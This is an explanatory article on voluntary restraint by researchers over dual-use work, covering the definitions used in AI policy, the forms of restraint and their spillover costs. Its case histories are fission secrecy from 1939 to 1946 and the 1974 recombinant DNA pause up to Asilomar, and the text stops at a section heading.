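# Voluntary restraint by researchers on dual-use AI, and its effects on peaceful research

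## Forms of restraint and how they affect peaceful research

Scientists have at times limited their own work because others could use it to do harm. Physicists withheld results on nuclear fission in 1939, biologists paused some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and since the late 2010s AI researchers have withheld some of their models, methods and data. Such restraint is voluntary when researchers impose it on themselves and no law requires it. It may prevent a weapon or an accident, but it may also slow, or occasionally help, research that nobody meant to limit. These side effects are called spillover.

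### Two senses of dual-use

People use the term "dual-use" in two senses. In the narrow sense, used in export-control law, a dual-use item has both civilian and military applications. Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) quote the European Union's version of this definition in *Thorny Roses* and object that it fits only some of the work in their field, language technology. In the broad sense, a dual-use technology has a main purpose that is good, or at least not bad, and a possible harmful use that its developers did not intend. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) adopt this sense in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*

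The choice between the narrow and broad senses of "dual-use" decides what a promise of restraint covers. A laboratory that has promised to hold back dual-use work in the narrow sense could still publish a program that writes convincing fake news stories, arguing that it has no particular military application, but a promise in the broad sense would rule this out. *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025) names malicious cyber activity and political influence operations as things the broad sense adds. The broad sense can also leave out work that the narrow sense covers. Air-defence software is military on any reading, but plenty of engineers would deny that it is harmful, and Righetti and Boulanin warn against equating military use with misuse.

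Without a further limit, the broad sense of dual-use covers nearly everything. In *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) give the example of the kitchen knife, which is used in at least half of knife crimes, though nobody blames the manufacturer. They suggest counting a technology as dual-use only if it has a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through malice or negligence. Because they include negligence, their definition covers a virus that escapes from a careless laboratory. Kaffee and colleagues would exclude that case because they count only intentional, malicious reuse.

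### What researchers can hold back

The forms of restraint below are ordered from those that stop the research to those that stop only some uses of it. Refusing a client comes last because it limits whom researchers work for but still lets them study the topic.

- Leaving a topic means that researchers drop a question, or never take it up, so that no result exists for anyone to misuse.
- A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of research, for a set time or until stated conditions are met, like the pause that influenza researchers began in 2012.
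- Delayed or redacted publication lets the experiments go on and holds back the paper, or the details that someone would need to repeat them; with software it can take the form of staged release, in which developers publish in steps and watch for misuse before the next one.
- Guidelines with review let a project go ahead once colleagues or a committee have checked it against agreed rules.
- Controlled access gives the complete model, dataset or program only to users whom its owners have identified and approved.
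- A use-restricted licence lets anyone copy the work but forbids named uses, such as weapons.
- Refusal of a funder or employer withdraws one person's labour from one client, and everybody else remains free to do the job.

The first form is the most thorough and the hardest to defend for basic science. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) argues that limits on foundational machine learning research are misguided, and that only very specific strands of applied work, such as synthetic media, are reasonable targets. Even there, restrictions take away some scientific freedom. A moratorium is less restrictive because it is meant to end. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) distinguishes such delays from restraint in a stricter sense, a decision to withhold a technology indefinitely, and points to a surprising number of technologies that people abandoned or never built although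 many contemporaries thought them inevitable.

Righetti and Boulanin treat openness as a continuum, and think that closing research indiscriminately would be "a very damaging response". They advise fitting the measure to the risk, which they grade by likelihood and severity. Under controlled access, a program's owner can withdraw a user's approval, whereas the owner of a freely downloadable program with a restrictive licence can only take legal action against someone who already has a working copy. The threat of legal action is unlikely to deter an armed group.

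### Who makes the decision

Any of these limits, apart from a personal refusal, can also come from a company's management or a government, and may look the same from outside. Righetti and Boulanin describe how OpenAI released its language models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 in stages. That was a company's decision, and companies have commercial as well as safety reasons for secrecy. An engineer there who would rather have published everything did not practise voluntary restraint. Governments can also bind people who never agreed to the limits. In July 2026 the United States ended federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new and more harmful properties. *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, gives the details.

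Some cases fall between voluntary and imposed restraint. In 2013 a team at the California Department of Public Health reported what it thought was a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, and left the toxin's genetic sequence out of its papers. CIDRAP described this in 2015 as a rare example of researchers taking the initiative to limit publication. According to The Scientist's *Secret Botulism Paper Published*, federal agencies including the Department of Homeland Security had approved the papers on condition that the sequence stayed out. Both accounts can be true, because the team raised the problem and the government then attached a condition. The researchers were also state employees, which makes their restraint slightly harder to classify as voluntary.

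### How restraint reaches harmless work

Restraint affects peaceful research most directly through its scope, the set of experiments its wording covers. The US controls on pathogen research were imposed by a government, but a voluntary pledge can be worded just as broadly. Funding agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025 as possible gain-of-function work. About half concerned tuberculosis, a slow-spreading, treatable disease, according to Huxiu's Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The agencies also stopped some antibody studies with no direct link to a pathogen. The 2026 policy leaves the suspensions in place. ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, supports oversight in general but objects that the policy's broad categories will impede work on infectious disease.

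When nobody can say exactly what is allowed, cautious researchers may also avoid work that is permitted. Earlier US rules were based on a limited list of pathogens. The new policy is based instead on the potential consequences of the research, as Cobb (2026) explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*. A laboratory can quickly check a list, though a list is crude, whereas judging consequences means predicting how an experiment will turn out and how a reviewer will see it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, said that the policy in practice could end up anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Experts had made a similar complaint about the May 2025 executive order behind the policy, as the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health noted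 at the time.

Stigma can restrain researchers even without a rule. In 2003 members of the US Congress attacked a group of federally funded health studies, most of them on sexual behaviour and drug use. The National Institutes of Health defended every grant and withdrew none. *The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) reports a later survey of the scientists involved. Half now removed "red flag" words from their applications, 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and another 7% had reframed studies to look less sensitive. Four people had changed jobs because of the controversy. The controversy had nothing to do with weapons or epidemics, so the percentages will not carry over to dual-use research, but the same mechanism plausibly operates there.

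In the botulinum case, restraint affected peaceful research in two more ways, by keeping data from other scientists and by letting an error go uncorrected. The California team withheld the sequence because the antitoxins it had tried did not work. Other botulism researchers then complained that they could not get the bacterial strain either, so nobody outside the team could check that result. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) waited two years for the strain, according to Connecticut Public's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014). Once CDC scientists had it, they found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile neutralised the toxin in mice and in cultured nerve cells. The "new" toxin was a hybrid of two known ones, and the part that the immune system recognises closely resembled type A. Susan Maslanka, who led the CDC study, guessed that the California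 team had used an older and weaker antitoxin.

Paul Keim, a geneticist and former chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board, reviewed the affair in a commentary that CIDRAP summarised. He praised the team's sense of responsibility and the journal's decision to publish the warning without the sequence. But he thought that other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps even before publication, and that vetted researchers could have had the sequence in confidence. Instead, scientists had to determine it a second time. He proposed that a neutral third party hold such data, or that it be released by a fixed date. The department replied that it rarely found agents of this kind and, seeing no immediate threat, had chosen to be cautious. That is a fair defence of the first few months but a weaker one of two years, because physicians and emergency planners believed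 throughout that time that they had no treatment. Withholding the strain probably mattered more than withholding the sequence, since an antitoxin can't be tested on a sequence, though the sequence would have pointed to type A much earlier.

Restraint can also help research outside its target. A pause gives laboratories time to develop safer methods, which later projects can use. The public may trust a field more if its members warn of dangers before an accident happens. Researchers who leave a worrying topic also take their skills elsewhere, often to civilian problems. This last benefit is the easiest to observe. In a survey of language-technology researchers by Kaffee and colleagues, 22.7% said they limited misuse by choosing tasks they thought less prone to it, while 31.8% took no steps. Laboratories do not strictly need a pause to develop safer methods. Allen Segal of ASM told CIDRAP that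 the United States should invest in facilities and training for safe work rather than prohibit the research.

### An invented example

The numbers here are made up, to show how wording drives cost. Suppose that researchers agree on a six-month pause, and that its wording covers five dangerous projects and 15 harmless ones. The people who sign run 60% of each kind, so three dangerous and nine harmless projects stop for half a year:

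$$\text{dangerous: } 5 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.5 \qquad \text{harmless: } 15 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = 4.5$$

A project-year is one project halted for one year. The pause halts three project-years of harmless work for each project-year of dangerous work. If the organisers tighten the wording so that it covers only three harmless projects, the loss of harmless work falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.9 project-years, and the ratio of harmless to dangerous work halted falls from 3 to 0.6.

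The length of the pause doesn't affect the ratio, because a full-year pause would double both losses. Participation doesn't affect it either if signatories run the same share of harmless projects as of dangerous ones, but in practice they may not. If careful people sign and reckless people don't, the signatories might run 12 of the 15 harmless projects and only one of the five dangerous ones. Under the original wording, the pause would then stop six harmless project-years and half a dangerous one, a ratio of 12 to 1.

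Even a good ratio does not measure how much harm the pause prevented. Two of the five dangerous projects belong to non-signatories and continue during the pause. If all five seek the same result, and a signatory would have reached it in month two but a non-signatory reaches it in month four, the pause has stopped 1.5 dangerous project-years and delayed the result by two months. If the non-signatory had been ahead from the start, the pause would not have delayed the result at all. A two-month delay could still be very valuable if someone used it to finish a vaccine or fix a security hole.

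Scholars disagree about whether outsiders respond to restraint by racing ahead or by holding back too. Boulanin and colleagues call managing AI risk a collective action problem that self-governance cannot solve without governments. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* counters that abstaining sets an example which others imitate, and that "someone else will do it" would excuse everyone. The best available test comes from stem cell research and favours the view that outsiders race ahead. In August 2001 the US government restricted federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, found that the work shifted to US states with their own funding and to countries with looser rules. They also cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which people described American reluctance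 as an opening for them. But a president imposed that limit, on moral grounds that many scientists rejected. Outsiders might be more willing to heed a warning of physical danger from a field's leading researchers.

### How spillover would show up

To measure spillover, researchers can compare the restrained field with a similar unrestricted one. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, require that the comparison field be unaffected by the restriction, that it resembled the restrained field beforehand, and that its later course show what would have happened without the restriction. They compared stem-cell research with RNA interference, a gene-silencing mechanism that became a busy field at about the same time, and traced citations to each field's founding papers. US stem-cell research fell 35 to 40% behind its expected level, mostly between 2001 and 2003, and then recovered,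 thanks to elite universities and foreign partnerships. Vakili and colleagues compared embryonic stem-cell research with both RNA interference and other stem-cell research, counting publications over the decade. The US share was 34% for embryonic stem cells, 34% for RNA interference and 31% for other stem cells, and they concluded that the policy had no significant overall effect.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, since both show an early lag and a later recovery, but they show how much the answer depends on what one counts and for how long. Voluntary restraint is harder to study because Furman and colleagues' method requires a shock that the field did not expect, and scientists who organise their own pause know it is coming. Some may rush experiments through beforehand, and others may move into the comparison field and inflate its figures.

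Counts of projects or papers before and after a restriction are simpler but easier to misread. *Pathogen Security* cites figures from Dias and colleagues on the US laws that tightened control of dangerous microbes after the 2001 attacks.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | After 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 |
| *Klebsiella pneumoniae* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 |

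Increased funding raised total output on the regulated organisms, but output grew more slowly than funding. Output per dollar fell for every organism studied, including the unregulated bacterium *Klebsiella*, so the rules cannot explain the whole decline. Dividing out the *Klebsiella* trend leaves roughly a 3.7-fold rise in cost per paper for anthrax and a 1.5-fold rise for Ebola. Part of that rise may reflect a change in the kind of research, which the study did not examine.

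Neither method can detect a project that nobody proposed. The only evidence for those is researchers' own testimony, which depends on who chooses to answer. Kempner heard from 82 of the 162 scientists she approached, and those most upset by the affair may have been the most willing to reply. Kaffee and colleagues received 48 complete responses from 256 people who opened their survey, nearly all in Europe and North America. People also misjudge their own motives. A researcher who dropped a study for lack of money or interest may sincerely remember dropping it because of the controversy.

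## Physicists withhold fission results, 1939 to 1946

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and a few more neutrons. If on average more than one of these splits another nucleus, the number of fissions grows with every round in a chain reaction. A slow, controlled chain reaction would provide power, while a very fast one would cause an explosion and could be used in a bomb, so in early 1939 the key measurement was the number of neutrons released per fission.

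The first agreement to keep fission quiet lasted about a day. John Dunning's group at Columbia University in New York confirmed fission on 25 January 1939. Two days later Dunning wrote in his notebook that the group had agreed to keep it "rigorously quiet" because of what atomic energy could mean internationally (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986). But Niels Bohr and Enrico Fermi had already announced the discovery at a conference in Washington, and a newspaper there reported it on the front page on 28 January.

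### Szilard's appeal and Joliot-Curie's refusal

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. His British colleagues thought a chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind. The discovery of fission made one plausible. On 2 February 1939 he wrote from New York to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few that could measure the neutrons fission released.

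This letter was tentative. According to Weart (1976), in *Scientists with a secret*, the fullest history of the affair, Szilard wrote that perhaps publication should stop, that nobody had decided anything, and that a cable might follow. His recollections in *The Intellectual Migration* make the letter sound like a clear proposal that nobody should publish if fission released neutrons. Two days after Szilard wrote, Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, also wrote to Joliot-Curie and did not mention secrecy. No cable came for weeks. The French team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March it published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

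The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. They finished writing up their experiments on 15 March, the day German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to withhold them. Fermi had answered an earlier appeal with "Nuts!", but he agreed to go along with the majority and asked the journal to delay publication. When the French note arrived, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission.

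On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, another refugee physicist, cabled a specific plan to a friend in Joliot-Curie's team. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, so that the date of receipt proved who was first, but editors would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists quickly promised support. Bohr joined despite doubting that the plan would work, and a rival group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington joined too. The organisers also brought in John Tate, editor of the *Physical Review*, and now needed only the French to agree.

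Joliot-Curie's group refused to withhold its results. Its first cable called the plan "very reasonable" but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Carnegie group's work. Szilard answered the next day that this work concerned neutrons released some seconds after fission, which were harmless, and that the Carnegie group had promised to cooperate. Joliot-Curie replied that he wanted to publish now. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official account from 1945, attributes the refusal to one letter already in print. That can't be the whole explanation, because Joliot-Curie still refused after Szilard had dealt with the objection.

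Weart gives several other reasons, drawn from what members of the team remembered later. Joliot-Curie believed in open science on principle. The team expected rivals to publish first and take the credit, which it needed to raise money for nuclear power, a goal it thought much closer than any bomb. It also doubted that papers circulating in four countries could be kept from the Germans and Soviets. Finally, the team had trouble believing in an unprecedented pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. That apparent lack of support seems partly accidental, because Bohr and, reluctantly, Fermi had gone along with the plan, but neither had written to Paris to say so.

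Columbia gave up withholding its papers and asked the *Physical Review* to print them. On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Badash and colleagues trace what followed almost day by day. On 24 April two chemists in Hamburg wrote to the German War Office about a possible explosive, and on 29 April a conference held by the Reich Ministry of Education decided to secure all the uranium in Germany. On 26 April a British minister asked for government help in buying up Belgian uranium. Soviet physicists also reacted.

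Weart thinks the plan came "within an inch of success" and failed disastrously. Badash and colleagues are more sceptical of secrecy in general, since several laboratories were likely to find the same things at about the same time. The dates support Weart's view that the French paper set off official programmes. But Germans had discovered fission, and by June 1939 a physicist in Berlin had published a review that described a uranium explosion. Withholding the French paper might have delayed the programmes by some months, but probably not by years.

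### The Breit committee, 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American physicists mostly continued. In February 1940, Szilard held back his own long paper on how to build a reactor. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student in Fermi's circle, to withhold a doctoral thesis that was already in proof, and asked the US government's uranium committee to organise secrecy. At the committee's April meeting, an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

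Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found a way to do it. He sat on a division of the National Research Council, a body of scientists that advises the US government, and proposed there that somebody watch over papers on fission. The council set up a committee for all fields of military interest, with Breit in charge of the part that dealt with uranium. He later told Weart (1975), in the interview *Gregory Breit*, that he had described its subject as isotopes in order to avoid the word uranium. The procedure, which cryptographers would try in another form some forty years later, worked like this:

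1. A journal editor who had doubts about a paper sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through the main committee's chairman.
2. Breit posted it to the members of his subcommittee, who included Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, and asked whether it was safe to print.
3. He told the editor the outcome. Harmless papers went ahead.
4. The authors of a sensitive paper agreed to wait, and a small number of physicists could read the manuscript in the meantime.
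5. When the paper finally came out, it would carry its original date and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

No law backed this arrangement. Weart describes it as the work of physicists with no government participation, which is nearly right, although one member, Lyman Briggs, ran a federal bureau and chaired the government's uranium committee. Smyth called the arrangement "very successful in preventing publication", but also noted that so many physicists soon moved into war work that hardly any papers reached the reviewing committee. That committee therefore did most of its work over a fairly short period, and much of the later silence was due to a lack of papers to review.

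### Neptunium and plutonium

Two papers from the spring of 1940 show how a gap in the system could undo the effect of withholding a paper. In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a manuscript about uranium-238, the common form of uranium, which can't be used by itself as bomb material. Turner argued that in a reactor it would absorb neutrons and turn, by steps, into a new element that should be fissionable. The element, later named plutonium, offered the easiest route to a bomb, because chemists could separate it from uranium without sorting nearly identical isotopes. Szilard persuaded Turner to delay the paper, and it stayed unpublished until after the war.

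On 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had bombarded uranium with neutrons to make neptunium, which decays into plutonium. According to Weart, the two men hadn't connected their work with fission. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the publication, which helped Breit win support for his committee.

The letter reached German physicists that same month. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a close collaborator of Werner Heisenberg, had been considering neptunium as a bomb material. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) say in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* that the Berkeley letter corrected him by showing that neptunium soon decays into a long-lived element 94. Anyone who knew Bohr's theory of fission could then infer that element 94 might behave like the fissionable uranium-235, which was most of what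 German physicists would have learned from Turner's paper.

Turner's silence therefore seems to have made little difference after mid-June. The Berkeley letter did not lead to a German bomb either. Popp and colleagues point out that German physicists had no working cyclotron, the particle accelerator that Americans used to make the first plutonium samples, and never worked out a realistic bomb design. They think an all-out plutonium project begun by mid-1940 might just have produced a few bombs by 1944, but Germany never started one.

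### Graphite and heavy water

The strongest claim for the physicists' secrecy concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. The practical candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was extremely scarce. In April 1940 Anderson and Fermi found that carbon absorbed very few neutrons. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure, and Fermi lost his temper. George Pegram, the physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, finally asked Fermi to keep it secret.

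In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured a much higher absorption than Fermi had, and Germany went on with heavy water. Weart argued in 1976 that Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war if it had been published. Reed, in *Piles of piles* (2020), still attributed the German decision to Bothe's error.

More recent work makes the error look much less important. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and recalculated the measurements. Both sides let neutrons spread through a block of graphite, measured how far they typically travelled, $L$, and worked out the absorption from

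$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of atoms in a given volume, and $\sigma_a$ and $\sigma_s$ measure how readily an atom absorbs a neutron or scatters it. Physicists in both countries took $\sigma_s$ to be about 4 units (barns), where modern calculations give 4.93. Since $\sigma_s$ is in the denominator, their absorption figures came out roughly a fifth too high. Corrected, the figures look like this:

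| Graphite | Absorption (thousandths of a barn) | Impurity, as equivalent boron (parts per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens, Germany | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| AGX, United States | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| Speer, United States | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| AGOT, United States | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

A German theorist had calculated that a chain reaction could not grow if neutron absorption exceeded 7.8. Siemens graphite, the purest that Germany made in quantity, was almost exactly at that limit, so a reactor built from it would have been impractically large. The cause was boron, a strong neutron absorber that the furnaces of the time could not remove. American manufacturers could start with an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania. German imports of American coke had ended in January 1940, and the steel industry needed what was left.

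Fermi's secret figure would have told German readers that pure carbon was a good moderator and that the trouble lay in the impurities. But Heisenberg had predicted almost the same figure in 1939, and Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen found the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment. The German army's review of February 1942 mentioned the impurity and concluded that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Publication in 1940 might have started the search for clean carbon a year earlier. It would not have supplied the coke. (Fermi's figure, 3.0, was also too good for the commercial graphite he had used, and Park and colleagues think he got it by mistake.)

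Reed has since changed his account. He, Popp and de Klerk now judge Germany's choice of heavy water correct, and they date the German army's decision to May 1940, only weeks after Fermi's measurement. They slightly overstate the case in calling Bothe's measurement "absolutely correct", since Bothe and Jensen's value for carbon itself was more than twice the modern one. Still, the claim that secrecy led Germany away from graphite now looks weak. Secrecy may have had more effect on French and British physicists. Weart notes that French physicists who had escaped to England favoured heavy water, and that the British followed them in thinking carbon was an unlikely choice.

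### What readers could infer from silence

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, helped discover that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. He published this in the *Physical Review* in 1940. Ptak, a dealer in old science books, relays a Soviet biographer's claim that the lack of any American response helped arouse suspicion. By 1942 Flyorov was in the armed forces. He looked through foreign journals, saw that papers on nuclear physics had disappeared, and concluded that the Americans had a secret project. In April he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet project.

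Historians give this letter a smaller role than popular accounts such as Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, which put it at the centre of the story. Rudolf Peierls, who had worked on the British bomb, reviewed David Holloway's history of the Soviet project for The New York Review of Books in 1995. He wrote that it was unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference, because Soviet spies had by then obtained a British government report which concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Wilson Center's introduction to a letter by Kurchatov, the Soviet project's scientific director, likewise attributes Stalin's decision to start a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943 to both his scientists and his spies.

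The silence alerted Flyorov, but it probably didn't determine any decision in Moscow. Breit's committee wasn't its only cause, since by 1942 most American nuclear physicists worked for the government and had nothing they could publish. Soviet readers could also learn of the secrecy without inferring it from missing papers, because *Time* reported during the war that American scientific publications were under "voluntary censorship" and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of non-secret research.

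The inference worked in both directions, as Badash and colleagues report that American physicists noticed in late 1939 that German papers on fission were drying up too. Readers would almost certainly notice if a field that had been publishing every fortnight went quiet. The committee passed some harmless papers, which would have made the gap less obvious, but its purpose was to protect particular results, not to hide the fact that they were being withheld.

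### The cost to peaceful physics

Delayed credit is the easiest harm to document. In March 1946 Tate had 18 letters and articles that authors had voluntarily withheld, according to APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024). One was the first report of plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues had submitted in January 1941 and which wasn't published until April 1946. The promise about dates seems to have worked for them, and Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A young physicist with one good result and no reputation had more to lose. Szilard recognized this in 1940 and proposed paying such people extra for their silence, but the uranium committee did almost nothing about secrecy.

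The last months of the delay are the hardest to defend. The restraint had begun as a favour to the Allies, but by then it was partly a precaution against trouble at home. The government had already described the bomb project, including plutonium, in the Smyth Report of August 1945. Tate thought the papers added nothing to it, but he still asked permission to publish them. Edward Condon, president of the American Physical Society, replied that more delay would "do actual harm in interfering with research progress unnecessarily", but wanted to check every possible way because of the "spy scare hysteria". Richard Tolman, who had led the project's declassification committee, confirmed that neither author nor editor had any legal duty to consult anyone, but advised Tate to do so anyway.

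The harm to reactor science was probably larger, but nobody can measure it well. In an unpublished 1940 paper, Szilard concluded that a reactor could very likely be made to work, and Weart thinks publishing it would have stimulated reactor research in several countries. Some of that research would have aimed at producing electricity or radioactive materials for medicine. But the same reactor also makes plutonium, so the committee could not release the peaceful work separately from the military work.

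The comparison method used for stem-cell research works poorly here, because the war also drew researchers away from neighbouring fields of physics. The war brought reactor research far more money than it would have had in peacetime, and Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942. Physicists inside the project therefore learned faster than they otherwise would have, while everyone outside learned almost nothing. After the United States entered the war in December 1941, government secrecy would have kept the important papers out of print whatever Breit did. His committee could therefore have had a separate effect for only about 18 months from the summer of 1940, and some authors might have withheld their papers during that time even without it.

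Manley (1950), a Los Alamos physicist who took part in the declassification programme, quotes a committee that did not believe concealing scientific information could add to national security in the long run. By then physicists no longer decided what to withhold, because Congress had put atomic secrecy into law in 1946.

### Why physicists could agree in 1940

The difficulty of the experiments made agreement easier. Detecting the neutrons from fission took a strong radioactive source and considerable ingenuity, and in early 1939 only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing that kind of experiment. Nearly all important American physics papers passed through Tate's office, so one cooperative editor could put the organisers in touch with anyone who took up the subject. Most of the people involved knew each other.

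All this was also true in 1939, when the plan failed. By the summer of 1940 Breit needed far fewer people to agree. Physicists in Britain were already withholding their results and France was collapsing, so the organisers no longer had to persuade Joliot-Curie or anyone else abroad. Breit was also an American professor with a seat on an official council, whereas the appeal to Paris had come from two refugees. He recalled that he left Szilard off the list of people he consulted because of prejudice against Szilard.

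The German threat was the main reason physicists agreed to withhold their results. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, wrote to Breit that six months earlier he would have opposed any such procedure, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". The German army's advance into France, rather than anything about uranium, had changed his mind.

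## Biologists pause recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 to the 1980s

In 1974 a group of American biologists gave up certain experiments, announced this at a press conference, and asked laboratories everywhere to do the same. The physicists of 1940, by contrast, had gone on experimenting and hidden their results. The biologists feared that somebody might make a dangerous microbe by accident, not that an enemy would use their work.

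Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources, often from different species. In the 1970s they usually began with a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that a bacterium carries in addition to its chromosome. They opened the ring with a restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at one particular sequence, and used the same enzyme to cut a piece from another organism's DNA. EcoRI, for example, leaves "sticky" ends that pair with those of any other DNA it has cut, so the piece fits into the ring, and a second enzyme seals the joins. The scientists then put the ring into a bacterium, which copies the ring whenever the cell divides. Biologists call this cloning. If the piece contains a gene that the bacterium can use, the bacterium may also make the protein that the gene encodes, such as a hormone.

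The bacterium was nearly always *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. In theory, an escaped laboratory strain could pass on whatever gene it carried.

### From one laboratory to a worldwide appeal

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned such an experiment with his graduate student Janet Mertz. They wanted to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*. Mertz described the plan on a summer course in June 1971, and her instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other scientists and dropped the experiment. A year later Mertz made the joined DNA molecules by a much easier method. When someone at a conference asked whether she had put them into bacteria, she answered that she had sterilised them, as Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's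 Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*.

Berg's decision did not bind other researchers. By the spring of 1973 Stanley Cohen, also at Stanford, and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had put recombined plasmids into bacteria, and other laboratories were asking for the plasmids. Some of these laboratories wanted to do the tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up, according to Time's *Doomsday*.

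That June, Boyer described the work at the Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual meeting in New Hampshire. Two young researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning the participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to set up a committee, and to publish their request. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) gives the fullest account of what followed. The Academy chose Berg as chairman, and in April 1974 he and six colleagues met for a day. By then Mertz's fellow student John Morrow, working with Cohen and Boyer, had cloned frog DNA in bacteria, so the group knew that the method worked with animal genes too.

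The letter came out in *Science* in July 1974 as Berg, Baltimore and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). Its eleven signatories, who included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, asked scientists throughout the world not to start two types of experiment:

- Type 1 meant making new plasmids that could give bacteria a resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to form toxins, that those strains did not already have. It also covered new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless plasmids with the same combination already existed in nature.
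- Type 2 meant joining DNA from animal viruses, whether or not they caused cancer, to plasmids, other viral DNA or anything else that copies itself.

The signatories asked scientists only to "carefully weigh" plans to clone animal genes, because many animal cells contain sequences that also occur in certain tumour viruses. All other recombinant DNA work could continue. The deferral would last until someone had evaluated the hazards or found ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. The signatories also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They conceded that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that the deferral would hold back some worthwhile experiments.

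The letter was carefully drafted, but *Nature* dropped a word when reprinting it, and Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, read the result as a ban on work he had been doing for years. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, by contrast, stopped his own Type 1 experiments and sent hundreds of biologists a 16-page memorandum arguing for tighter limits.

### The Asilomar conference

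About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Most were molecular biologists, about 60 of them from outside the United States. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they file no stories until the meeting ended.

Agreement was hard to reach. On the second day Watson demanded an end to the moratorium he had helped to start, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Anderson asked which members of the plasmid panel had ever handled organisms that cause epidemics, and they admitted to little experience. On the third evening lawyers explained negligence and liability, and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might write the laboratory rules. Fredrickson thinks this frightened the scientists into uniting.

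The organisers wrote a draft overnight. On the last morning a large majority accepted the statement that "work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over". The pause had lasted seven months. Only four or five people voted against the whole document, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he couldn't endorse a text whose wording he hadn't seen.

### Containment in place of a halt

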